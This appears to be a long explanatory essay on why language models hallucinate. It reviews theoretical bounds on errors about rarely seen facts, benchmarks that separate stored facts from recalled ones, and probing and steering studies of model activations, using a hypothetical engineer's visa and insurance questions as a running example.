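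The last term is small for large training sets (0.007 with a million statements). The term before it is negligible for facts such as scholarly citations, because plausible false citations vastly outnumber real ones. Kalai and Vempala also show that the bound can't be made much higher, because a nearly calibrated model need not hallucinate more often than the share of facts seen once.

To get this result, they assume a world that never changes, training text without any falsehoods, at most one arbitrary fact per document and a model that generates text without a prompt. Real conditions are mostly worse, so these simplifications strengthen the argument. A more debatable assumption, made in the simplest version, is that all statements absent from the training text are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for facts like what someone ate for lunch, but not for subjects where a well-read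 person could make an educated guess.

The bound differs greatly between kinds of facts. Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of all posts about people's lunches occur only once, in which case a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it reports. Most publications appear many times, because authors list them on CVs and several indexes copy them. The bound therefore does not explain why models have made up references, including invented court decisions that lawyers were fined $5,000 for submitting in one case. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many references.

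For the engineer, the bound is more relevant to the small print of her insurance than to the visa limit. Many web pages give the limit, so a model's error about it can't be explained by the fact appearing only once. Outdated pages can cause such an error, but the bound leaves them out because it assumes an idealized world where facts don't change.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the relationship in simulations; monofacts are facts seen once. Hallucination varied with the novelty of the training set, as the theory predicts. But the size of the effect changed so much with the type of model, its capacity and the data that Miao and Kearns gave up trying to turn the bound into an exact formula. The bound is therefore safer for comparing kinds of facts than for predicting a particular model's error rate.

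### The birthday example

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to cover models that are asked questions and can reply that they don't know. In the paper's opening example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model with openly available parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn.

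If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text occur exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to give wrong birthdays at least 20% of the time. The model may have memorized some or all of the birthdays that occur once, but their number matters because it indicates how many birthdays the text never mentions. The errors therefore concern obscure people, and models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong.

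The 20% is also approximate. The older bound is useless for birthdays at its 99% level of certainty, because each person has only 364 wrong dates, and 300/364 is 0.82, far more than the 0.20 it is subtracted from. The newer theorem replaces that term with 2/364, or about 0.005, and has a different term for the size of the training set:

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

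If the one-off share stays at 20%, a perfectly calibrated model would have an error rate of at least 7.7% with a million training examples, 18.0% with a hundred million, and 18.9% with a billion. More text would lower the share if it repeated the same people's birthdays, but it would also bring in new people. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once no matter how large the collection grows. Removing duplicates from the training text can also turn a repeated statement into a one-off.

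### Telling valid text from invalid text

Kalai and colleagues derive these results from a more general argument that also covers mistakes unrelated to rare facts. They compare generating text with a yes-or-no task they call Is-It-Valid, which is to sort statements into valid ones and errors. Half of the statements are valid ones drawn from real text, and half are errors picked at random. One can use any language model for this task by accepting the statements it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejecting the rest.

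This sorter accepts an error only if the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. If it accepts a tenth of all possible errors, their probabilities add up to more than a tenth, so the model generates errors more than a tenth of the time.

When the sorter rejects valid statements, the argument uses calibration. Suppose these rejected statements make up a tenth of real text. A calibrated model then puts about a tenth of its probability on statements below the cut-off. The valid ones are few and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so they account for little of that tenth, and the rest goes to errors.

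Adding the two effects gives:

error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |V|/|E| − miscalibration

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The factor of 2 appears because valid statements and errors each make up half of the pile. If the model sorts no better than chance, as with the birthdays of people it has never read about, its sorting error rate is one half and it is wrong nearly every time it gives a date. The inequality implies that generating valid text is at least as hard as telling it from invalid text, but it doesn't show that a model that sorts well will also write well.

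A model can also get systematic facts wrong if it can't represent the pattern. Kalai and colleagues give the example of trigram models, an old type of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and the same sentence beginning with "He" should continue with "his mind". The last two words are "out of" in both cases, so a trigram model makes the same prediction for both. Across the two sentences, it is wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

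In a more recent case, DeepSeek-V3 was asked in ten trials how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. It answered "2" or "3" each time, although there is only one and spelling is highly systematic. One difficulty is that a single token can cover several letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and got it right. A model can also learn a pattern well and still be wrong because the pattern is a popular misconception. The theory therefore implies only that a model's general advice avoids one cause of error that affects isolated facts, not that the advice will be good.

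### Whether a model can avoid hallucination

Kalai and Vempala warn against taking the title of their paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, to mean that hallucination is inevitable. Their bound applies to a pretrained model that is calibrated, and developers can change both conditions. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system with a list of questions and answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. It would not be calibrated in their sense, because its output would look nothing like natural text. Post-training also makes models less calibrated. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary for general readers, likewise says that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining when uncertain. Kalai and colleagues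 think hallucination persists largely because tests give no credit for abstaining.

Looking facts up also helps. Kalai and colleagues say their general analysis covers models that search, but the count of one-off facts includes only what a model could have learned from its training examples. If the chatbot opens the immigration department's page during the conversation, it gains a fact that the count leaves out.

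Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether giving up calibration would be enough by itself. They define innovation as giving any probability to statements that are absent from the training text. If the training text is entirely true, a model that hallucinates must innovate, since every falsehood is absent from the text. They prove that the converse nearly always holds. If there are at most K true statements and |U| statements are absent from the training text, a model that innovates also hallucinates with probability at least 1 − K/|U|. With a million truths and a trillion unseen statements, this bound is 99.9999%. This is because a model can either spread its probability over many unseen statements, most of which are false, or concentrate it on a few, which are probably false.

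Das and Srivastava also show that a larger training set doesn't remove the problem for a model that keeps innovating. Kalai and Vempala's bound weakened as the training set grew, unless they made an extra assumption about probabilities, so it remained possible that enough text would eliminate hallucination. The new bounds depend on how much the model innovates, not on the size of the training set.

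Their experiment is less persuasive than their proofs. They trained n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it, on 2,350 short customer reviews. They asked human and AI judges whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts the judges rejected closely followed the share that were absent from the training data. But a garbled sentence that doesn't read like a review is very different from a confident error about a visa.

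The proofs also assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This rules out using general patterns to judge new cases, as an adviser does. Nobody has written about this engineer and this job, so a model that never went beyond its training text could not address her situation. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on whether outputs are correct could reduce hallucination without preventing innovation.

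### Limited memory

To abstain, a model must distinguish facts it has learned from statements that merely resemble them. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) shows that this takes memory, and that a model with too little of it will accept some falsehoods even when its training data are perfect and it gets full marks for rejecting anything it was not taught. In the paper's setting, the model only has to recognize a fixed set of random facts among a huge number of plausible alternatives, which it does by scoring how likely each statement is to belong to the set.

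One might expect a model with too little memory to forget some facts or to become less sure of everything. Guo and Li prove that neither is the most efficient solution under the loss function they study, a standard one that penalizes confident errors heavily. The best strategy gives every fact the same high score, gives most falsehoods a score of zero, and gives the remaining falsehoods exactly the same high score as the facts. The proportion q of falsehoods that get the high score depends only on the memory available:

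memory per fact = log₂(1/q) bits

Each additional bit of memory per item halves the proportion of false items a model accepts. Suppose a model has to recognize 10,000 code numbers of 13 digits each and has 10 bits of memory for each one. It will accept one false number in 1,024, which is nearly ten billion of the ten trillion possible numbers. Storing the list exactly would take about 31 bits for each number.

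A stricter cut-off would not help this model, because any cut-off that excluded the false numbers would exclude all the true ones too. For other models, Guo and Li prove that, with a fixed amount of memory, changing the cut-off to accept fewer falsehoods means rejecting more of the facts the model was taught. Abstention is therefore only a partial solution. A model can always avoid false statements by saying "I don't know" often enough, but it will then say so about questions it could have answered correctly.

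The experiments roughly matched the theory. Guo and Li trained very small models to recognize 15,145 random strings of letters, and some false strings scored as high as the true ones. They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a small pretrained language model, on random 13-digit numbers and on the ISBNs of real books. For both, it used 14–22% more information than the theoretical minimum for its level of error. General knowledge from pretraining helped the model learn faster but did not measurably improve the trade-off between information and error. Both experiments tested whether models could recognize codes, a much narrower task than answering questions. Nobody knows how much memory a commercial chatbot devotes to facts about immigration.

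Memory limits also favor general patterns over isolated facts. Guo and Li argue that language and reasoning compete with random facts for the same limited capacity, and that the patterns take priority because they improve the model's predictions more. A rule of grammar, for example, is useful on far more pages than an ISBN. The earlier comparison of two Olmo models, in which the one better at mathematics recalled fewer facts, fits this account but is too weak to confirm it. If it is right, outside sources help because a model that can look up a fact doesn't need to store it.

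### Educated guesses about new cases

Scientific hypotheses fall between arbitrary facts and strictly systematic ones. Chemists can't deduce every new material from known ones, but they consider some combinations of elements more promising than others. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) therefore drops the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. It adds a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training text makes plausible but doesn't settle. A discovery is a true statement from this frontier, and a model that searches there for discoveries will also produce false statements.

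If the statements that a model generates from the frontier have an average probability γ of being true, it can expect γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for every frontier hallucination. That is one discovery per hallucination when γ is 50%, nine per hallucination when γ is 90%, and one for every nine hallucinations when γ is 10%.

In this theory, facts that appear only once in the training text limit both discovery and hallucination, because they indicate how much the text leaves out. Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by training two openly available models to propose materials with specified properties, and small changes to DNA sequences that would produce a specified activity. They varied the share of one-off examples from 0 to 100% while keeping the number of examples the same. In materials science, an example was a one-off if no other example combined the same chemical elements. They counted a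 discovery when a model produced exactly the recorded answer for a case it had not seen. For materials, that meant a formula added to the database after the training data was collected.

Discoveries increased with the share of one-off examples in both fields and both models. In materials science they still increased when the number of different element combinations was held constant, so greater variety does not explain the increase. When the researchers tested one of the models on unseen materials from the same period as the training data, hallucinations increased along with discoveries. The relationship disappeared when they trained that model on the same examples three or five times, which also made its calibration worse. These experiments test the theory somewhat loosely, because a combination of elements that appears once is not the same as a fact that appears once. They also required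 an exact match, so a different but equally good material counted as a failure.

Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, find a related benefit of tolerating errors in a more abstract setting. Some collections of formal languages are impossible to generate from if an algorithm must eventually stop making mistakes, but become possible if it may keep making them forever, even at a rate that shrinks to zero.

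Like a scientific hypothesis, a recommendation to the engineer is a new statement that general patterns can make more or less plausible but can't prove. This view of judgment is more hopeful than one in which all unseen statements are equally doubtful. But we should still expect a model to make some bad judgments about new cases along with good ones, unless something else, such as a lookup or a test, separates the good from the bad.

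### How many facts a decision needs

The theory so far concerns single statements, but advice usually depends on several. As a simplified example with invented percentages, suppose a piece of advice mentions ten facts and the adviser gets each one right 95% of the time, with independent errors. The probability that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If only two of the ten affect the decision, the probability that both are right is 0.95², or about 90%, even though the adviser knows no more than before.

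Facts needn't be either decisive or irrelevant. Let e be the probability that the adviser gets a fact wrong and s the probability that such an error would change the recommendation. If we ignore errors that cancel each other out, the probability that the recommendation survives is:

(1 − e₁s₁) × (1 − e₂s₂) × … × (1 − e₁₀s₁₀)

If each fact has a 5% chance of being wrong and each error has a 20% chance of changing the recommendation, the result is again about 90%. For a numerical limit, s depends on how far the person's figure is from the limit. A chatbot could understate the 2025 limit by up to 26% and still give the engineer the right answer, but understating it by about 8% would be enough to mislead the colleague whose care costs C$25,000.

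It also matters which facts are decisive. Suppose eight of the ten are general facts that the adviser gets right 99% of the time, and two are specific facts that it gets right only 60% of the time. Its average accuracy is still 91%.

| What the recommendation depends on | Probability that the decisive facts are right |
|---|---|
| All ten facts, each 95% reliable | 60% |
| Two facts, each 95% reliable | 90% |
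| Two general facts, each 99% reliable | 98% |
| Two particulars, each 60% reliable | 36% |

The last two rows describe the same adviser. It would probably give sound advice on whether to plan ahead before moving abroad, but probably not on a choice that depended on a visa rule and an insurance exclusion.

The assumption of independence is unrealistic. If all the errors came from the same outdated web page, the ten facts might be either all right or all wrong, and the probability that all ten were right would then be 95% instead of 60%. The toy model also leaves out errors in the adviser's reasoning.

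Within these limits, the need for factual knowledge depends on how sensitive the decision is to each fact. An adviser with poor factual knowledge could improve a great deal by recognizing which facts are decisive and looking those up. In the last row of the table, raising the two particulars to 99% reliability would raise the probability from 36% to 98%, while perfecting the other eight facts would not change it. A model could learn from many other people's cases the general pattern that a job abroad may depend on a visa rule and an insurance exclusion, without getting the details of either right.

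## What facts models hold and can state

Learning theory suggests that models will be weaker on isolated facts than on general patterns, but it doesn't show how many facts a given model has learned. Researchers have tried to measure this since at least 2019, when Fabio Petroni and colleagues had language models fill in blanks in factual sentences. A model that gives a wrong answer on such a test may never have learned the fact, or it may have the fact stored in its parameters but fail to produce it.

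### Stored facts and usable facts

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called WikiProfile to separate these two failures. The test has ten questions on each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

Two of the ten questions test encoding, the storage of a fact in the model's parameters. In one, the model has to continue the Wikipedia passage, which is cut off just before Paterson's name. In the other, the passage leads into a direct question about his name. Four more questions test knowledge, and the model gets no passage. It has to name the bassist who formed the band in two of them and the band that the bassist formed in the other two, with different wording each time. The last four questions are multiple-choice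 versions of these four.

Thirteen models answered each question eight times, with a second model grading the answers. A question's grade g is the share of correct answers among those that were clearly right or wrong:

g = correct / (correct + incorrect)

A model encodes a fact if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding questions. It knows the fact if g is above 0.5 on all four knowledge questions. Calderon and colleagues measured knowledge both with and without "thinking", in which the model writes out intermediate text before it answers. This gives five profiles, shown here with the percentage of facts that fell into each for three of the models:

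| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | yes | only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure | yes | no | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
| Encoding failure | no | no | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |
| Inference without encoding | no | only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

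Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, among the strongest models at the time, encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. Larger models mainly store more facts. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% of facts, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32% because the larger model had stored many more facts that it could fail to recall.

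Some of this gap comes from the definitions, since a model needs only one success out of two to count as encoding a fact but four out of four to count as knowing it. Without thinking, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83% of the facts it had encoded and both reversed questions for 74%, but it passed all four for only about 65%. Someone who asks about a fact in only one direction would see fewer failures than the 65% figure suggests. The passage might also help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess from it. Even so, GPT-5 failed at least one direct question for 17% of the facts it had encoded, which is a high rate for an adviser.

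To give better advice, a model that lacks a fact needs an outside source, but one that has stored it may only need a better question or more time.

### Supplying the first piece of the answer

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested for recall failure with a different method, questions and models. People who can't quite produce a word often get it once they hear its first sound. Sok and colleagues gave 16 openly available models the first token of the correct answer and let them finish it. They focused on answers at least two tokens long, so that the cue was never the whole answer.

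In English, starting the answer with this one token corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. It corrected at least 40% in the models with 70 and 72 billion parameters and in all the others except the three weakest. A random first token made every model less accurate, so the improvement did not come simply from starting the answer for them.

The cue itself could help a model guess the answer, just as someone who has no idea where the 1900 Olympics took place could guess Paris after hearing that the answer starts with "P". To test for this, Sok and colleagues compared the correct first token with an incorrect one from another question. They matched the two for type of answer (a city with a city, for example) and for the probability the model had given each one. A model that only used the cue as a hint should continue from the "L" of London as confidently as from the "P"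 of Paris. The four models they tested continued more confidently from the correct start in 60–67% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

This is good evidence that the models had stored something about many of the answers, but the preference is modest. Some of the corrected errors were probably lucky guesses, so the range from a fifth to a half is only a rough estimate of how many errors are recall failures. In a second check, Llama 3.1 8B reasoned through each question 16 times without a cue. At least one attempt was right for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. One success in 16 attempts is a generous standard, though, because the model could also meet it by guessing.

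First-token cueing can't help the engineer with Crohn's disease, since whoever supplies the token must already know the answer. The models rarely found the right start on their own. When Llama 3.1 8B tried 36 possible first characters and scored the results, its accuracy barely improved, because it usually gave the highest score to its original wrong start.

### Why thinking helps with simple facts

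In WikiProfile, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly, at least for models trained to think. It recovered at most about 20% of the facts that the model had not encoded. It is less obvious why thinking helps here than in mathematics, because remembering who played bass in a band involves no steps to work through.

Calderon and colleagues favor the explanation that thinking helps a model find what it has stored. They also considered two others. Thinking could make answers more varied, which would give the model more chances to be right by luck, but the models trained to think were right more consistently across their eight attempts, which greater variety can't explain. Thinking could also let a model deduce the answer from other facts, but these questions call for little deduction. The Gemma models, which weren't trained to think and were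 only prompted to reason step by step, became less consistent, so the benefit may depend on training.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why reasoning helps models recall facts. They replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. On a difficult factual quiz, accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, so some of the benefit comes from extra computation, regardless of the text's content. Real reasoning helped more. The model tended to recall related facts while reasoning, and giving it a short list of these facts with reasoning switched off recovered most of the gain in how often at least one of several attempts was right.

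The same mechanism can mislead a model. Gekhman and colleagues used a search-enabled model to check the intermediate facts and found that reasoning with invented facts was considerably more likely to end in a wrong answer. A chatbot that reasons about the engineer's question before answering might recall a visa rule it would otherwise have missed, or it might invent one and base the rest of its reasoning on it.

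Training after the initial stage can improve or damage a model's recall. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can make a model reliably give correct answers it previously gave only rarely, without adding new facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models don't use their best reasoning for recall by default, and that similar training can improve it. But *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) describes a model whose score on TriviaQA, an open-ended quiz, fell from 65% to 44% after fine-tuning on a specialized subject, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly. Those tests used different questions, so the results don't prove that the model could still recognize the answers it had stopped giving, but they fit the other evidence.

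### Reversed questions

A model may correctly say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, then fail to say which famous band played its first gig there. Researchers call this the reversal curse, after a 2024 paper by Lukas Berglund and colleagues. In WikiProfile, 12 of the 13 models recalled fewer encoded facts when the question reversed the order in the source text. Thinking reduced GPT-5's gap between the two orders from nine percentage points to two.

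Reversed questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form, and for nine models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have learned the association in both directions but have trouble recalling one. But I would expect the same result from a model that had learned only one direction.

 

If "Oasis" is one of the options, such a model could recall where Oasis first played and check that against the question. This requires recall only in the forward direction, from the band to the place.

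Other work suggests that models store the two directions separately. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) analyzes a simplified model in which forward facts occupy one block of a matrix and reversed facts another. Training on forward facts alone fills the first block and leaves the second at zero. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that reduce the reversal curse. Even the models that could answer in both directions seemed to store each direction separately, with little sign of a single shared fact.

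This weakness could affect advice, because people often give information in the reverse order from the text a model learned from. An official page names a rule and then lists the circumstances in which it applies, whereas the engineer describes her circumstances and the chatbot has to supply the rule. The comparison is only suggestive, because none of these studies tested that kind of reversal, which involves more than swapping two names.

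### Rare facts

Models also recall facts less well when the subject is obscure. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, but it could directly recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Thinking helped more with the rare facts and narrowed the recall gap from about 21 points to 12.5.

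Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured the effect over a much wider range. They had 38 models list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked whether the references existed and had the right details, and another model judged their relevance. For 16 of the models, the following formula fitted the quality of the references, on a scale from 0 to 1:

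quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of published works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula gives about 0.58 for climate change and 0.15 for rural school dropout. A model must be about twice as large to reach the same quality on a topic with a tenth as much literature. The formula explains 60% of the variation, so it predicts the overall trend better than it predicts how any one model does on any one topic.

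The largest model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. A much smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, gave nine references on political science, eight of which were the same book by Robert Dahl with different publication years.

Smith and colleagues attribute such errors to interference from other facts, whereas Calderon and colleagues think models store most rare facts but can't easily retrieve them. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because even a seldom-visited Wikipedia page is probably in every developer's training text, while a paper on rural schooling may barely appear there. Smith and colleagues also measured only what the models produced, so their data can't show whether a missing reference was never stored or couldn't be retrieved. They didn't control the training text either, and the number of published works is only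 a rough proxy for how often a topic appears in it.

### What models say without a specific question

In all these tests, someone already knows what to ask. If the engineer doesn't know that Canada has a cost limit, she won't ask about it, and the chatbot has to bring it up. Tests of what a model mentions without being asked are closer to this situation.

One approach, called knowledge materialization, is to ask a model for everything it knows about a subject, then about every new name in its answer, and so on. An earlier project used this method to extract 100 million statements about six million subjects from a model. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, turned the idea into a benchmark called BeQu. It has 10,000 subjects drawn at random from Wikipedia, each with a set of reference facts that a model extracted from the Wikipedia article and from web search results. They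 tested 20 models on 500 of the subjects and scored two things:

- precision, the share of the model's statements that the reference texts support
- recall, the share of the reference facts that follow from the model's statements

No model did well on both:

| Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.9% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 26.4% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 88.7% |
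| GPT-5 Nano | 8.9% | 92.8% |

A recall below 35% is compatible with the finding that strong models have stored nearly every fact they were tested on, because the two tests define recall differently. In WikiProfile, a model recalls a fact if it correctly answers specific questions about it. In BeQu, the model has to state the fact without being asked about it, and any fact it leaves out lowers its recall, even one it would have given if asked. Each subject has 110 reference facts on average, but the prompt suggests that five or ten statements may be enough for a little-known subject. A model that listed 23 true statements, each matching a different reference fact, would have a recall of 21% even if it knew all the rest.

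Some of the reference facts are also noise. When Giordano and Razniewski ran the facts taken from web results through their own precision check, only 56% passed, partly because the check missed relevant passages and partly because some facts were off topic. The 35% is therefore a poor estimate of how much models know. It better reflects how selective they are, and the prompt explains only some of that selectivity. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 for longer lists, its recall rose from 20.7% to 27.4%, while its precision fell from 77.7% to between 71% and 73%.

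The trade-off between precision and recall partly reflects how often a model gives an answer. Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of the 500 subjects with little reasoning, but for only 15 with a lot of reasoning. Its recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6% with the extra reasoning, while its precision fell from 85.3% to 76.9%. Low precision can also come from unconfirmed statements, which aren't necessarily false. The reference texts contradicted 8.8% of Gemini 3 Flash's statements and neither supported nor contradicted another 27.2%.

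Giordano and Razniewski also made up 100 subjects, including a Dresden underground railway and a Helios Prize for Digital Arts. The prompt told the models to return an empty list for any subject they didn't know, so the right number of statements was zero. The three models they tested all invented facts:

| Model | Invented subjects it described | Statements about them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22 of 100 | 213 |
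| DeepSeek V3.2 | 43 of 100 | 1,944 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 91 of 100 | 617 |

These inventions are a more serious problem for advice than omissions. If a chatbot leaves out the visa limit, the engineer may still hear about it from an official or an employer, but she may base her plans on a work permit that the chatbot made up.

### The facts that advice depends on

Wikipedia is a favorable place to test a model's knowledge, since developers are likely to include it in training and many other sites repeat its content. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to other sources. They also chose facts that have a single correct answer and don't change over time, which makes the test fair but rules out facts like the Canadian cost limit. BeQu's subjects also tend to involve stable facts. In a sample of 100 subjects, the researchers judged that for 75 the relevant facts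 would never change or were unlikely to.

Local facts appear much harder. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) tested 13 models on 14,782 questions about 526 US counties, drawn from official statistics, local news and community forums. The best score on questions without a numerical answer was 56.8%, by Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. On numerical questions, such as a county's median household income, the best was 15.5%, by GPT-4.1 with web search, even though answers within 2% of the true figure counted as correct. But web search lowered GPT-4.1's score on the non-numerical questions from 47.0% to 35.6%.

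These models were from 2025, and newer ones may search far better. The 2% margin is also stricter than many decisions need. A figure that was 5% off could be good enough for comparing the cost of living in two counties, but not for deciding whether someone with an income close to the limit qualifies for a benefit.

Other facts can't be in a model's parameters. Pretraining can't teach a chatbot what the engineer's treatment costs, which medicines she takes or what her insurance policy excludes. She has to supply these facts herself, and even a chatbot that had stored every fact in WikiProfile would have to recognize that it needed to ask her.

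## What measurements inside models show

A model's answers reveal little about how it arrived at them. Researchers can also record the activations of openly available models, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token. If the engineer's chatbot gave her the 2021 visa limit, its activations might show whether it had stored the newer figure too, and whether either figure affected its advice.

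### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read information from activations. To build one that detects errors, they have a model answer thousands of questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and save the activation h from one layer at one token. The probe multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability with the logistic function σ:

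probability that the answer is right = σ(w · h + b)

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to fit the marked answers, and the researchers then test the probe on new questions.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, used probes to tell right answers from wrong ones in four small models and ten datasets. The probes worked best on the tokens that contain the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures discrimination but not calibration. On TriviaQA, the probe for Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best method based on the model's output probabilities. On mathematics problems, the figures were 0.92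 and 0.71.

The probes were much less useful on kinds of tasks they weren't trained on, and rarely beat the output probabilities there. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several signals of truth, each tied to a skill, and no universal one. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), which examines 12 models, also distinguishes a signal that depends on information from the question from one that comes from the generated answer alone.

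A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the model may not use it. The probe may also have picked up something else. Models answer questions about famous people more accurately, for example, so a probe could predict many errors just by detecting fame. To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. They can set some of them to zero (ablation), replace them with activations recorded on another text (patching), or add a chosen direction v with strength α (steering):

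new h = h + αv

Interventions can mislead too. A strong push along a direction may put the model into a state it never reaches by itself. The resulting behavior shows an effect the direction can have, but not necessarily one it normally has.

### Answers that a model recognizes but doesn't give

Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and let the probe choose one. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer. The model's activations therefore helped identify right answers that the model usually failed to give.

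Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used this observation to define hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out*. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible incorrect one, and measure knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its activations ranks more pairs correctly than any score based on its output probabilities. They tested three models with seven to nine billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question.

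One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Two of the candidate answers were correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, which gives eight pairs. Gemma 2 9B scored them as follows:

| Scoring method | "Volvo Buses" | "BMW" | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of generating the answer | about 0 | 0.761 | 3 of 8 |
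| Probability of calling the answer true when asked | 0.980 | 0.941 | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | 0.465 | 0.024 | 8 of 8 |

The model never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it first. Across all questions, the probe detected on average 40% more knowledge than the best output-based score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated it.

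These results are stronger evidence of stored facts than ordinary error detection, because the probe has to rank different answers to the same question and can't succeed just by recognizing a famous subject. But the term "hidden knowledge" may overstate the probe's certainty, since it gave "Volvo Buses" less than an even chance of being correct even while ranking it first. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the researchers had added the correct answer whenever the model failed to produce it, but someone asking a model for advice can't do that. Neither study changed the model's activations, so neither shows that the information influences what the model says.

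### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Interventions have shown that models use a simpler kind of information, whether they recognize a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many directions, with only a few active at a time. Some directions were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones, across all four categories.

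Steering the smaller Gemma model along the "unknown" direction made it decline nearly every question, and could make it decline even a question about a famous player. Removing that direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but steering it along the "known" direction made it invent an answer. The "unknown" direction worked partly through attention, the operation that moves information between tokens. It reduced the attention that later parts of the model paid to the name, so they retrieved fewer facts about it. The steering was about twice as large as the activations, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that other mechanisms are also involved.

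Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, appears to decline to answer unless it recognizes the subject. Signals for "can't answer" are active at the start of any conversation, and signals for familiar names suppress them. This can go wrong when the model knows a name but not the fact requested. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. The signals for a familiar name were only weakly active, and suppressing them enough made the model decline. It had declined without any intervention when asked about a less famous researcher.

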